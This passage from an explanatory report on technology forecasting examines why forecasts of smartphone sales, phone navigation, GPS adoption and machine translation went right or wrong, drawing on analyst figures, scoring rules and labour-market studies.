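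Specialists may also understand a technology much better than they understand its buyers. *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, by Tichy, examined two large expert surveys, from Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998, and found that people who rated themselves as top experts on a topic tended to be too optimistic. Tichy attributes this to their personal involvement and to their underestimating how hard it is to turn an idea into a working product and get people to use it. Such optimism would lead experts to expect adoption too early, whereas underestimating exponential growth would lead them to expect it too late. Experts could make both mistakes about the same technology, and the net error would depend on how far ahead they were forecasting.

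### Amara's law

According to Amara's law, people overestimate technologies in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. The law is named after Roy Amara, a policy analyst at the Institute for the Future. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* attributes both errors to technologists' habit of looking at the technology rather than the economy around it. At first they overlook purchasing rules, staff training, incompatible systems and users' routines. Later they overlook how much other firms will build on the technology once people have dealt with those obstacles.

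One of Digitopoly's examples is VideaHealth, which sells software that finds cavities in dental X-rays. Dentists welcomed the help, but they were persuaded to buy the product by its coloured overlays, which they could show to patients reluctant to have a filling. The company learned this from dentists and changed its design. A forecast based only on how accurately the software found cavities would have missed both the early difficulty and the reason for the later sales.

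Digital music fits the whole saying. File compression worked well in the 1990s, but legal music services had to wait for licences, payment systems and suitable devices. During the lawsuits over Napster, an early file-sharing service, an observer could reasonably have thought people had exaggerated the technology's importance. Subscription streaming later changed how most of the industry sold music.

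These cases make Amara's law plausible, but they do not show how often it holds. If it applied to dates, short-range forecasts would tend to be too early and long-range forecasts too late. Mullins's plot of timing errors against how far ahead the forecasts were made shows no such pattern. This is only weak evidence against the law, because all the forecasts were made at least ten years ahead and the plot left out predicted events that never happened. The law is also about the size of a technology's effect, which can be larger than people expected even if the technology arrives on time.

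A forecaster who assumes linear growth when adoption follows an S-curve can overestimate adoption early and underestimate it later, as Amara's law describes. Suppose that, at launch in the falling-price example, a forecaster had expected adoption to rise by five percentage points a year. The forecast would be 15% in year 3, about twice the actual 7.6%, and 40% in year 8, about half the actual 78.7%. Whether the forecaster seems too optimistic or too pessimistic therefore depends on the year in which the forecast is checked.

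### How a good forecast can look wrong

A forecaster can also look badly wrong without having made any mistake. Suppose a forecaster knows that a technology has a 40% chance of becoming reliable enough for most of its potential users within five years. The forecaster also knows that 50% of potential users will adopt it by then if it does, and only 10% if it does not.

If a technology has a 40% chance of becoming reliable enough to reach 50% adoption, and a 60% chance of reaching only 10%, the median forecast is 10% and the mean is 26% (0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 10%). If the technology becomes reliable enough, adoption will be five times the median forecast and almost twice the mean. Otherwise, adoption will match the median but be less than half the mean.

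The median is also very sensitive when the chance of success is near 50%. If that chance rises from 49% to 51%, the median jumps from 10% to 50%, so two experts who almost agree could publish very different medians.

The best single-number forecast depends on the scoring rule. On average, a forecaster does best by giving the median if the penalty is the size of the error, and the mean if the penalty is the square of the error, which punishes large misses more heavily. A reader who sees only "10%" can't tell whether the forecaster was confident of slow adoption or thought rapid adoption was almost as likely.

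Suppose forecasters predict the adoption of many separate technologies of this kind, and about four in ten become reliable enough. Someone who looks only at the successes will find a median forecast of 10% and actual adoption of 50% every time. The forecasters will seem strongly biased towards caution, even though their probabilities were exactly right.

A fairer test would be to ask forecasters for the probability of each outcome and score their answers over many questions. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The table compares three forecasters, each of whom gives the same probability of success every time, when the true chance is 40%.

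| Stated probability | Score if the technology succeeds | Score if it fails | Average over many technologies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.49 |

The forecaster who said 90% looks best by far after one success, but over many technologies that forecaster does worst and the one who said 40% does best. The same principle applies to forecasts of adoption levels. A good scoring rule rewards putting high probability near the actual outcome and penalises ranges that are too wide or too narrow.

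Detecting a modest bias takes many forecasts. If 20 independent technologies each have a 40% chance of success, between 4 and 12 of them will succeed about 96% of the time. Even 12 successes would therefore not prove that forecasters who gave those odds had been too cautious. Technologies that depend on the same components or policies also tend to succeed or fail together, so 20 related forecasts provide less evidence than 20 independent ones.

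Most of the old forecasts cannot be tested this way because they contain no probabilities. Kott and Perconti also removed the qualifications from some forecasts to make them easier to judge. A statement that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well became a statement that it would be. Scoring that statement as right or wrong then penalises a forecaster who had expressed reasonable doubt.

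Some organisations now record their forecasts as probabilities and check them against outcomes. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) used Brier scores and calibration to assess Open Philanthropy staff's predictions about grants, and found that longer-range predictions were no less accurate. Technology forecasters often wait much longer for their results. *Overconfident Pessimism* notes that weather forecasters learn every week whether they were right, while someone predicting a technology may have to wait 5 or 30 years.

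## What did forecasters get right and wrong about smartphones and phone navigation?

Analysts began forecasting mobile phone sales before the first commercial American network opened in 1983, and their early forecasts were far too low. Some later forecasts of smartphone sales were close, but leading research firms were badly wrong about whose software the phones would run. Makers of dedicated satellite navigation devices expected phones to compete with them, but investors seem not to have expected phones to offer directions for free.

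### The forecast of 900,000 subscribers

According to a story that business writers often repeat, AT&T asked the consultancy McKinsey in about 1980 how many people would use mobile phones in 2000, and lost interest when McKinsey answered 900,000. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* tells this version and compares the forecast with an actual 109 million American users. The So What? newsletter's *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* (2024) also credits McKinsey, but says the 900,000 was for the whole world. Sheth and Sisodia, business professors writing in the mid-1990s, instead attribute a forecast of 900,000 American users to AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs.

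No original document appears to be public, so it is unclear who made the forecast or what it covered. Sheth and Sisodia's account is the oldest of the three, which slightly favours Bell Labs, but they wrote it about ten years after the event.

The number also fits poorly with what AT&T had learned from its own customers. Davis's *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services* describes a trial that AT&T began in Chicago in 1979, offering the service to 2,000 customers partly to measure how demand varied with price. When companies applied for the first licences in 1982, the usual estimate based on that trial was that 2% of the population would subscribe, or about 4.6 million people, five times the famous forecast.

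The forecast of 900,000 subscribers may originally have been for 1990, with the date changed to 2000 in later retellings. RCR Wireless' *15 Years of Cellular Service Shows What Has Changed and What Hasn't* (1999) says many early estimates put the number of American subscribers below 1 million in 1990. A forecast of 900,000 for that year would still have been much too low, since InternetNews' *Wireless broadband changing face of telecom* cites census figures of 5 million users in 1990, but it would have been wrong by a factor of about five instead of about 120. The change of date is only a guess, and confirming it would not settle who made the forecast.

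AT&T had been asking the government for radio frequencies for mobile phones since before 1968, and in 1979 it offered to build networks covering 70 cities within five years. It lost the business in 1984, when an antitrust settlement broke up the company and gave its mobile networks to the new regional telephone companies. A low forecast may have made AT&T more willing to give them up, but the settlement is enough to explain the loss.

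### Why the early forecasts were too low

The United States reached a million mobile phone subscribers in 1987, less than four years after the first network opened. In a 1986 survey of 27 local networks, operators had 14% more subscribers after six months than they had forecast. Forecasts for later years missed by more. The US government's audit office, GAO, reported in *Telecommunications* (1995) that analysts in 1993 had expected 25 million subscribers by 1997, but the country passed that number by February 1995.

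Not every forecast was too low. Davis, writing in the late 1980s, reports that some forecasters expected at least 4% of the population to subscribe to mobile phone service within five years. By late 1993 the United States had over 13 million subscribers, about 5% of the population. Manufacturers had earlier prepared for more customers than they found. Crump (1986), in *An Economic Examination of 'Less Than Fair Value' Pricing by Japanese Producers*, reports that American factories could make over 335,000 car phones in 1984, when Americans bought about 70,000.

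Those phones had a list price of about $2,500, and in 1985 a typical subscriber also paid $197 a month. An estimate of 2% was reasonable for a service at that price. Ten years later, according to Sheth and Sisodia, the cheapest portable phones cost less than $100, many network operators gave phones away to people who signed a contract, and the average bill was about $70. Business users bought 71% of the phones sold in 1988, but by 1994 personal users slightly outnumbered them.

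These new customers also disrupted the growth curve. In about 1996, Kelly, an analyst at the International Telecommunication Union, wrote in *Forecasting the mobile communications market* that forecasters had underestimated the market for a decade. Growth rates in most countries had begun to decline, as they would on an ordinary S-curve, but rose again from early 1993. In the United States, growth slowed to 32% in 1992 and recovered to 46% in 1993. Someone who fitted a curve to data up to 1992 would have concluded that the market was maturing.

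Kelly found different causes in different countries. Germany had moved from analogue to digital networks, Hong Kong had relieved a shortage of network capacity, the Philippines had licensed new competitors who cut prices, and Swedish shops had started selling phones to households as everyday goods. The pattern resembles the earlier two-group example, in which the second group of buyers doesn't appear in the sales figures until the price falls to what they will pay. But in Hong Kong, people had already been willing to buy, and the networks could not serve them.

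### How many smartphones?

By 2006 analysts had several years of smartphone sales to work from. The research firm Informa forecast that sales would rise from 75.1 million that year to 333 million in 2011, Mobile Marketing Magazine reported. Another firm, In-Stat, expected more than 480 million in 2011, according to LinuxDevices' *Mobile phone market to top $250 billion by 2011* (2006). Both forecasts came before the iPhone went on sale in 2007 and the first Android phone in 2008.

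Three years later, two more firms expected much slower growth. MarketingProfs reported that Infonetics expected sales to grow by 21% a year from 2008 to 2013. That implies sales of about 361 million in 2013, based on a University of North Dakota figure of 139.3 million for 2008. Ovum expected sales of 406.7 million in 2014, according to MediaPost's *Ovum*.

In March 2010, MacTech's *Smartphone market will eclipse computers by 2012* (2010) reported the research firm Gartner's estimate of 491.9 million for 2012. *Android smartphone share to rise, prices to fall* (2011) gives Gartner's forecasts of April 2011. The table takes the 2011 outcome from a count by the research firm IDC, reported in the Journal of Accountancy, and later outcomes from Gartner (2014), Gartner (2015) and Gartner (2016).

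| Forecaster | Forecast made | Year forecast | Forecast sales (millions) | Actual sales (millions) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-Stat | 2006 | 2011 | over 480 | 495 | about 3% too low |
| Informa | 2006 | 2011 | 333 | 495 | 33% too low |
| Infonetics | 2009 | 2013 | about 361 | 968 | 63% too low |
| Ovum | 2009 | 2014 | 407 | 1,245 | 67% too low |
| Gartner | by March 2010 | 2012 | 492 | 680 | 28% too low |
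| Gartner | April 2011 | 2012 | 630 | 680 | 7% too low |
| Gartner | April 2011 | 2015 | 1,100 | 1,424 | 23% too low |

All seven forecasts were too low, but by very different amounts. Small errors mean little because the firms did not agree on past sales. For 2012, Gartner counted 680 million smartphones, while IDC counted 725 million in *Worldwide Smartphone Shipments Top Billion Units* (2014). The two firms' figures for mobile phones of all kinds could differ by more. Elmer-DeWitt noted a gap of 77 million in *Missing* (2010).

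At least one forecast seems to have been too high. ABI Research (2006) expected smartphone sales of 123 million in 2006, but sales reached that level in 2007, according to University of North Dakota figures. ABI may have counted more kinds of phone as smartphones, since Informa's estimate for 2006 was about 40% lower.

The forecasts from 2009 were worse than those from 2006, although the forecasters had three more years of data and had seen the iPhone. Ovum's growth rates implied about 240 million sales in 2011, well below what Informa had predicted in 2006 and about half the actual number. Smartphone sales had grown by 14% in 2008 and by 13% in the year to the first quarter of 2009, in the middle of a recession. Infonetics and Ovum predicted that growth would speed up to about 20% a year, but it averaged 47% from 2008 to 2013.

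Smartphone sales grew fastest in 2010 and 2011, by about 70% and then 60%. BGR's *Actually, smartphone growth has been just what was projected in 2006* suggests that Informa's forecast was too low because such fast growth had seemed unlikely at the end of a five-year forecast. The article still calls the forecast a success, because Informa had expected smartphones to make up more than 25% of phone sales in 2011 and the actual share was about 31%.

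Gartner's forecast of smartphones' share was even closer. In October 2009 Gartner expected smartphones to make up about 37% of handset sales by 2012. The actual share was 39% by Gartner's later figures and 41.7% according to IDC's *Worldwide Smartphone Shipments Top One Billion Units for the First Time*. But if its forecast of 491.9 million smartphones was part of the same projection, Gartner expected total handset sales of about 1.33 billion, and people bought about 1.75 billion. Its forecasts of smartphone sales and total sales were both roughly a quarter too low, so the errors mostly cancelled out in the share. Ovum expected smartphones to make up 29% of handsets in 2014, but they made up about two thirds.

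### Handset prices and carrier subsidies

Gartner's analysts recognised in 2009 that adoption depended on the cost of owning a smartphone. Comms Business' *Worldwide mobile device sales set for flat growth in 2009* reports their warning that mobile operators might make smartphones too expensive for the mass market by requiring a costly data plan with every one. They also expected the average price of smartphones and other advanced phones to fall by only 3% in 2010.

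By April 2011 Gartner expected prices to fall much further, with 67% of smartphones selling for $300 or less by 2015 and the greatest growth coming from cheaper Android phones in emerging markets. Google gave the Android software to manufacturers free, so any of them could make a cheap smartphone without writing an operating system. IDC named low cost as one of the main reasons for growth in 2013, according to CIO's *Global smartphone shipments topped 1 billion in 2013*, and Gartner named low-cost phones in emerging markets as a main driver in 2015. Gartner had identified the right price trend and buyers, yet its sales forecast for 2015 was 23% too low.

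In the United States, the shop price of a phone depended heavily on the operators. The cheapest iPhone cost $499 in June 2007. A year later its successor cost $199 with a two-year AT&T contract, but the data plan cost $10 a month more. Customers paid $300 less upfront but $240 more over the two years, so they saved only $60 overall. Sales rose steeply after the change, which suggests that the initial payment had put people off. However, the new phone also had a faster connection, and Apple opened its App Store at the same time.

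A forecaster can extrapolate the falling cost of screens and chips, but a subsidy depends on how much an operator thinks a customer is worth. Forecasters could get some guidance from the operators' earlier behaviour. Operators had subsidised ordinary mobile phones since the 1980s, and by the mid-1990s they were spending about $500 to win each new customer.

### Which software would win?

Ovum's analysts understood in 2009 that apps had become important. According to FierceWireless' *Smartphones*, they wrote that demand for apps from independent developers had begun to drive handset sales in 2008, and they expected developers to help Android grow. But they predicted that Symbian, the system on most Nokia phones, would still lead in 2014 with 43% of the market, and that Android would have 18%. Android's actual share was 80.7%, and Symbian had almost disappeared.

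Gartner made a similar mistake that year. It expected Symbian to lead in 2012, with Android, Apple, Microsoft and BlackBerry's maker at about 13% each, according to AppleInsider's *Gartner's iPhone, Android predictions radically revised in a year and a half*. By 2011 Android had grown so fast that both Gartner and IDC expected it to lead in 2015, with Microsoft's new system, Windows Phone, in second place. IDC's figures appear in Redmond magazine's *Smartphone Market To Grow* (2011), and Gartner's in Engadget's *Gartner* (2011).

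| Forecast | Year forecast | Android: forecast | Android: actual | Microsoft: forecast | Microsoft: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, 2009 | 2012 | about 13% | 66.4% | about 13% | 2.5% |
| IDC, March 2011 | 2015 | 45.4% | 81–85% | 20.9% | 1–2% |
| Gartner, April 2011 | 2015 | 48.8% | 81–85% | 19.5% | 1–2% |

The actual figures for 2015 are market shares for the third and fourth quarters, with the third-quarter figures taken from Gartner (2015). Gartner's 2011 forecast implied sales of about 215 million Windows phones in 2015, but people bought about 10 million in the second half of that year.

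Both firms' forecasts relied on Nokia. In February 2011 Nokia, then the largest phone maker, announced that it would replace Symbian with Windows Phone. Gartner raised its forecast for Microsoft "solely" because of this alliance, expecting Nokia to sell mid-priced Windows phones in large numbers by the end of 2012. Nokia had the factories and shops to do so, and Symbian had held 37.6% of the smartphone market in 2010. The forecast depended on many Symbian users staying with Nokia when it changed the software.

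By the end of 2012 it was probably too late for Windows Phone to catch up. Android and Apple's iOS together rose from 68.1% of smartphone sales in 2011 to 87.6% in 2012, so developers had good reason to write for those two systems first. Windows Phone also could not run the apps written for Microsoft's previous phone system, so it started with few apps. Gartner described its performance in 2014 as flat. The shortage of apps is one likely reason, because even a cheap and reliable phone was not enough if it lacked the apps that its owner's friends and bank used.

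Weintraub (2011), in *IDC*, doubted the forecasts when they appeared, accepting the firm's figures for 2011 but not those for 2015, because the market leader had not existed three years earlier. IDC had made its forecast conditional: the Los Angeles Times' *Smartphone market up 55% in 2011* (2011) reported that in June 2011 the firm expected Windows Phone to take second place "assuming that Nokia's transition to Windows Phone goes smoothly". The transition went badly, so strictly the forecast was never tested. But most of the uncertainty lay in that assumption, and IDC gave no probability for it.

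As late as July 2014, Gartner (2014) expected Windows phones to rise from 4% of the market that year to 10% in 2018. Their share for 2014 turned out to be 2.8%. Gartner's 2011 forecast for Apple was much better. It assumed that Apple would protect its profit margins instead of cutting prices to gain customers, and so expected the iPhone's share to slip slightly after 2011. The share was 19.1% in 2012 and 15.9% in 2015.

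BGR calls Informa's good sales forecast "something of a hollow victory", because most phone makers knew in 2006 that smartphones would sell well, and knowing this did not save them. Nokia and BlackBerry's maker had large businesses built on older software and keypads. They needed to know how soon customers would want touchscreens and a wide choice of apps, which they could not learn from a forecast of total smartphone sales.

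### GPS accuracy and the first navigation devices

Satellite navigation had to pass a threshold of accuracy before it could guide a driver cheaply. The US military runs the Global Positioning System (GPS), and during the 1990s it deliberately degraded the civilian signal. A receiver could be wrong by about 100 metres, enough to put a car on the wrong street in a city. President Bill Clinton ended the practice in May 2000, and typical errors fell almost immediately to between 10 and 20 metres.

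Car navigation was possible with the degraded signal, but expensive. Throughout the 1990s, Japanese manufacturers sold built-in systems. These combined GPS with sensors that tracked the car's movement and software that matched its path to the nearest plausible road. Surveyors and ships used correction signals from ground stations. With the accurate signal, a small receiver could guide a driver on its own, with no connection to the car.

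The change in accuracy made the market possible, but mass adoption still took several years, and an analyst who expected a boom in 2001 would have been too early. The Dutch company TomTom began selling its first stand-alone car navigator in 2004, after memory, screens and receivers had become cheaper. By 2008 it was selling about 12 million devices a year.

### When directions became free

In 2007 TomTom, a maker of navigation devices, offered about €2 billion for Tele Atlas, one of the two main suppliers of digital road maps. Its American rival Garmin offered €2.3 billion, and TomTom won with €2.9 billion. Nokia agreed to pay $8.1 billion for the other supplier, Navteq. These companies were betting that road maps would remain scarce and valuable, although a takeover bid is not a forecast of sales.

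Nokia's purchase also shows that phone companies already expected people to navigate by phone. By the summer of 2009, Americans could buy TomTom's iPhone app for $99.99 or pay their operator about $10 a month for directions. At those prices, a driver who already owned a dedicated device had little reason to switch to a phone.

On 28 October 2009 Google announced free spoken turn-by-turn directions for Android phones in the United States. It had just replaced Tele Atlas's American maps with its own, so it no longer needed a supplier's permission to give directions away. Garmin's shares fell by about 16% that day and TomTom's by about 21%. Investors had known for years that phones could navigate, so the size of the falls suggests that the price and timing surprised them. Nokia made its own phone navigation free three months later.

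The effect on device sales was less abrupt. Garmin's accounts show these revenues from its automotive and mobile division, which sold mainly car navigators:

| Year | Revenue | Change on previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $2.54 billion | – |
| 2009 | $2.05 billion | −19% |
| 2010 | $1.67 billion | −19% |
| 2015 | $1.06 billion | −9% a year on average since 2010 |

Google's free directions cannot explain why revenue started to fall, though they probably prevented a recovery. Revenue fell as fast in 2009, when the service existed for only the last two months, as it did in 2010. The recession and price cuts had already hurt the business, and many interested drivers already owned a device. TomTom had written off about €1 billion of Tele Atlas's value in its 2008 accounts, before Google announced the service.

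The fall was also slow because many people did not yet have a suitable phone. Google's service first ran only on phones with the newest version of Android, and smartphones made up less than a third of handset sales worldwide as late as 2011. People without a suitable phone still had to buy a navigation device. Garmin recovered by selling sports watches and equipment for boats and aircraft, and by 2019 its total revenue was higher than in 2008.

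### Waze and the number of drivers on each road

Waze, an Israeli navigation app founded in 2008, depended on its users for traffic reports and, in many places, for the map itself. It tracked drivers' phones to find roads and measure speeds, and volunteers corrected the results. The first drivers in a new area therefore helped build a service that was not yet much use to them. Waze made the work into a game by giving them points for driving on unmapped roads.

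A simple calculation shows how many drivers the app needed. Suppose 1,200 cars an hour use a main road and 0.1% of them run the app. On average, 0.2 users pass every ten minutes. If they arrive independently, the chance that at least one has passed in the last ten minutes is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. If 1% of drivers use the app, the average is two users and the chance is 86%. But on a side street with 120 cars an hour, the chance is only 18% even if 1% of drivers use it.

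Waze could therefore be useful on one city's main roads and almost useless in the next city. A million users spread evenly over a large country might produce worse traffic reports than 50,000 in one city, so the national total was a poor guide to whether the app was about to take off. Google avoided much of this problem because it could collect speeds from people who had opened its maps for other reasons. In 2013, Google bought Waze, which then had about 50 million users, for roughly $1 billion.

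### Which thresholds could an analyst have seen coming?

The US government had announced the change in GPS accuracy four years in advance. Under a presidential directive of March 1996, the degradation would end within ten years, and the president would review it every year from 2000. An analyst could have predicted with some confidence that the change would come between 2000 and 2006, provided that the military found another way to deny the signal to enemies. The military met that condition by learning to block GPS in a chosen region.

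Regulation also made it foreseeable that phones would contain GPS receivers. The US telecommunications regulator required mobile operators to locate their customers' phones so that emergency services could find callers. Operators that chose to do this with equipment in the handset had until the end of 2005 to get suitable phones to 95% of their customers. Some missed the deadline, but an analyst in 2001 could reasonably have expected GPS in tens of millions of American phones within several years.

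It was harder to predict when free directions would arrive because that depended on one company's decision. By 2008, Google already gave away maps and Android, earned its money from advertising, and was sending camera cars along American roads. From this, an analyst could have told Garmin's investors that the price of phone navigation might fall from $10 a month to nothing, and estimated the effect on device sales, even though Garmin's sales history showed no sign of the change.

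Forecasters could also have estimated the density of users Waze needed before it launched, using traffic counts and a judgment about how recent a report must be. Predicting whether enough drivers in a particular city would tolerate an empty map until the app reached that density was much harder. Waze's records of how many new users returned after a week would have been better evidence than any national forecast, but outsiders could not see them.

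## Did machine translation spread when its quality crossed a threshold?

Machine translation became good enough for different users at different times over several decades. People who wanted the gist of a foreign web page could use free online services from the late 1990s, when the output was still too poor for most professional work. Translation agencies later began paying people to correct machine drafts, but many clients in law and medicine still pay for human translation. Forecasters were much too optimistic about quality in the 1950s and roughly right in 2016. Official projections of translators' jobs were less accurate, first too low and then too high.

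### The 1954 demonstration and the ALPAC report

In January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed journalists a computer translating Russian sentences into English. The program used about 250 words and six grammar rules, and its designers had picked sentences it could handle. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, predicted that "five, perhaps three, years hence" electronic translation might be achieved in important areas of several languages. He also estimated that 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Hutchins (2004) found both claims in press reports of the time.

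The US government spent about $20 million on machine translation and related work over the next decade. The National Academy of Sciences' Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) then reviewed the results. Its report, *Language and Machines* (1966), reprints parts of a Russian article on space biology translated by four recent systems. One version turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets", and two left many words in Russian. The committee remarked that the 1954 sentences, which were simple or specially selected, were more readable. Dostert had based a forecast about ordinary text on a demonstration that avoided most of the difficulties such text presents.

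In tests on physics texts, people read raw machine output 21% more slowly than a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Having a person correct the output, known as post-editing, made it more readable but used up the savings. When the Georgetown team tried to produce useful translations in 1962, post-editing took slightly longer than translating from scratch and cost more. In ALPAC's own experiment, the two took equally long. The US Air Force's post-edited translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while contract translators charged $33. Nelson (1967) reported in Science that ALPAC thought raw output was much cheaper than human translation but not good enough to use.

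A simpler computer aid than machine translation already saved translators time. At a German military translation agency, a computer printed a glossary of the technical terms in each text. In a test of just four translators, those with only ordinary reference works took 66% longer on average than those with the glossary.

ALPAC concluded that no machine translation of general scientific text was "in immediate prospect" and that a sudden success was very unlikely. This forecast proved much better than Dostert's. The committee did not rule out success in the long run, and it quoted Victor Yngve of MIT, who was convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible some day but called the date "anybody's guess". Yngve also expected rapid progress in computers to make such translation economical once it was possible.

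ALPAC was less far-sighted about demand. It found a surplus of translators, since one government service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in an average month. Requests for one set of free translations were five times what the programme could supply, but the committee refused to count this as a shortage because it thought demand for almost anything free was insatiable. Free web translation later met that kind of demand.

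Government funding fell after the report, although Pangeanic, a translation company, points out that some American projects continued. If the cuts slowed progress, ALPAC's forecast was partly self-fulfilling.

### Free web translation and neural networks

Frey, an Oxford professor who studies AI and work, describes Babel Fish, launched in 1997, as one of the first widely accessible online translation services. Google Translate followed in 2006 and its mobile app in 2010. For people who would never have hired a translator, translation became cheaper, faster and more convenient as well as better, so quality alone cannot explain why use grew.

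In 2016 Google began replacing its statistical system, which assembled translations from short phrases, with a neural network that processed whole sentences. Wu and colleagues (2016) reported in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* that the new system made 60% fewer errors on average than the old one when tested on isolated simple sentences. This was probably when translation quality jumped, if it ever did.

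The same year, Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* They asked when a machine would translate most types of text, in most popular languages, about as well as someone fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation. The median forecast was 2024.

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system had matched professional translators on Chinese–English news. *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, 2018) found that professional translators still preferred the human versions when they judged whole documents instead of single sentences. The survey had set a lower standard than professional skill but for a much wider range of texts, and it did not name a test for deciding when that standard had been met. Any date between about 2018 and 2024 is defensible for meeting it, so the forecast was either accurate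 or a few years too late.

### When is correcting faster than translating?

A machine draft saves a translator time only if checking and correcting it takes less time than translating from scratch. Suppose a page from a product manual takes 50 minutes to translate from scratch. Checking a machine draft against the original takes 15 minutes, and fixing each error takes another 2.5 minutes. If the draft has 20 errors, checking and correcting it takes 65 minutes, 15 minutes longer than translating the page without it. With 14 errors the two methods take equally long, and with four errors the draft takes 25 minutes to check and correct, half the time.

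The break-even point depends on what the text is for. The table gives invented figures for four uses. The time limit is the longest a page can take before the machine draft stops being worthwhile.

| Use | Time limit per page | Checking | Time lost per error | Break-even number of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading for the gist | 10 minutes | none | 15 seconds | 40 |
| Product listing | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 1 minute | 20 |
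| Product manual | 50 minutes | 15 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 14 |
| Contract | 60 minutes | 40 minutes | 5 minutes | 4 |

A casual reader usually has no other translation, so the 10 minutes is how long they would puzzle over the page before giving up. A seller can ignore clumsy phrasing and fix only what might mislead a buyer. In a contract, someone has to check every clause, and one wrong term may affect several others.

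If a system starts at 60 errors a page and the number falls by 20% a year, casual readers can use it from year 2, sellers from year 5, translators of manuals from year 7 and translators of contracts from year 13. Steady improvement reaches one group after another, as the falling price did in the earlier example. A sudden improvement can bring in several groups at once. If a new system cut errors by 60%, from 30 a page to 12, sellers and translators of manuals would start using it, but translators of contracts would not.

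Checking also limits the savings. Even a perfect draft would save the contract translator only a third of the time if someone still had to check every clause.

By 2010 post-editing was saving time on some commercial texts. In *A Productivity Test of Statistical Machine Translation Post-Editing in a Typical Localisation Context*, Plitt and Masselot had 12 translators translate texts for the software company Autodesk with and without machine drafts. With the drafts, they produced 74% more words per hour on average, with individual gains from 20% to 131%. This kind of text had therefore passed its break-even point at least six years before Google's neural system appeared.

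Terribile's later paper *Is post-editing really faster than human translation?* covers 90 million words that 879 linguists translated or post-edited for one translation company. Even with neural machine translation drafts, post-editing was usually, but not always, faster than translating from scratch.

An agency can reach its break-even point before its translators do, because it often pays by the word or by the minute of video instead of by the hour. ALPAC noticed that people would post-edit for less per word even though it took them as long as translating. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* gives a recent example from subtitling, where a big agency paid $5 per minute of video for translation and $1.50 for post-editing. To earn as much per hour from post-editing, a translator would have to work 3.3 times as fast. They would have to finish the manual page above in 15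 minutes, which is enough time to check the draft but not to correct any errors.

Many experienced translators told the newspaper that they refuse post-editing work, and one who accepts it said that doing it carefully is two or three times harder than translating. The agency still saves money, as long as it can find someone to accept the lower rate and its clients accept the result. According to Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*, a machine draft with a human check costs about 40% less than conventional translation. Clients in law and medicine often pay the full price because an error could cost them far more.

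### What happened when quality improved?

The clearest evidence of a gain from better translation comes from online shopping. In 2014 eBay introduced its own machine translation system to translate searches and listing titles for buyers in Spanish-speaking Latin America. Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2019), in *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, compared the change in American sellers' exports to those countries with the change in their exports to other countries. They estimated that the new system raised exports on the site by 10.9%. The estimate in an earlier version of the paper was 17.5%.

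This happened two years before Google's switch to neural networks, so translation was already good enough to help shoppers choose. Because eBay changed its system on a known date for some countries and not others, it is easier to separate the effect of translation from the general growth of online trade here than in most evidence on free translation.

*AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, an INSEAD working paper, treats the introduction of Google's neural translation system as a natural experiment and finds that it reduced the number of human translation jobs completed on a large online marketplace. Google's earlier system was also free, so the most likely explanation is that some clients who had found the old output unusable thought the new output was good enough.

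ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, took away more work. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2023), in *AI and Jobs*, compared freelance translators on another online platform with similar freelancers in construction design, which ChatGPT had hardly affected. After the release, the translators took on 9.0% fewer translation jobs, and their estimated earnings from those jobs fell by 29.7%. The earnings figure is less certain than it looks, because percentage changes based on logarithms are unreliable when so many values are zero. About four fifths of the translators' monthly records showed no translation job before the researchers matched the two groups.

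The number of jobs fell further after March 2023. Qiao and colleagues suggest that employers needed time to find out whether ChatGPT could replace a translator. OpenAI also released a better model, GPT-4, that month, so the further fall may reflect both employers' delay and the better model.

They explain their results with a model in which AI lowers freelancers' costs but also takes some of their customers. Up to a certain level of AI performance, each improvement benefits workers because the first effect is larger, and beyond that level each improvement harms them. (The researchers call this level an "inflection point", but it isn't the inflection point of an S-curve.) Web developers, who took on 6.4% more jobs after ChatGPT's release, seemed to be below that level, and translators above it. Of the eleven other kinds of freelance work the researchers looked at, some went from gaining with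 the first version of ChatGPT to losing with GPT-4, but none went the other way, as the model predicts.

Other data on freelancers show a similar pattern. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes research in which writing and translation jobs declined after ChatGPT's launch, while the number of active freelancers fell more slowly. The Financial Times cites an Oxford index in which new translation projects on major online marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after the launch. Because the index figure is a simple before-and-after comparison, some of that decline may have other causes.

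These results fit a series of thresholds better than a single one. Software companies were saving time with machine drafts by 2010, shoppers were buying more in 2014, some clients stopped hiring freelancers after 2016, and more did so after 2022. The neural system improved quality abruptly, but if nearly all users had been waiting for that improvement, earlier systems would have had little effect and ChatGPT would have changed little. The researchers all studied well-known launches, however, so their results provide little evidence about how many users switched in the years between.

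### Ten-year projections of translators' jobs

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics regularly projects employment ten years ahead. It counts translators, who work with text, together with interpreters, who work with speech or sign language. The table compares five of its projections with later counts. The projections come from the 2010–20 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*, Media Dis-n-Dat's *Interpreter jobs expected to be employment growth area* (2010), NYU (2017), Slator and O*NET's *Colorado Employment Trends*.

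| Projection period | Projected growth | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–18 | 22% | 49% |
| 2010–20 | 42% | 34% by 2023 |
| 2014–24 | 29% | 23% |
| 2016–26 | 18% | 8% by 2025 |
| 2024–34 | 2% | −2% by 2025 |

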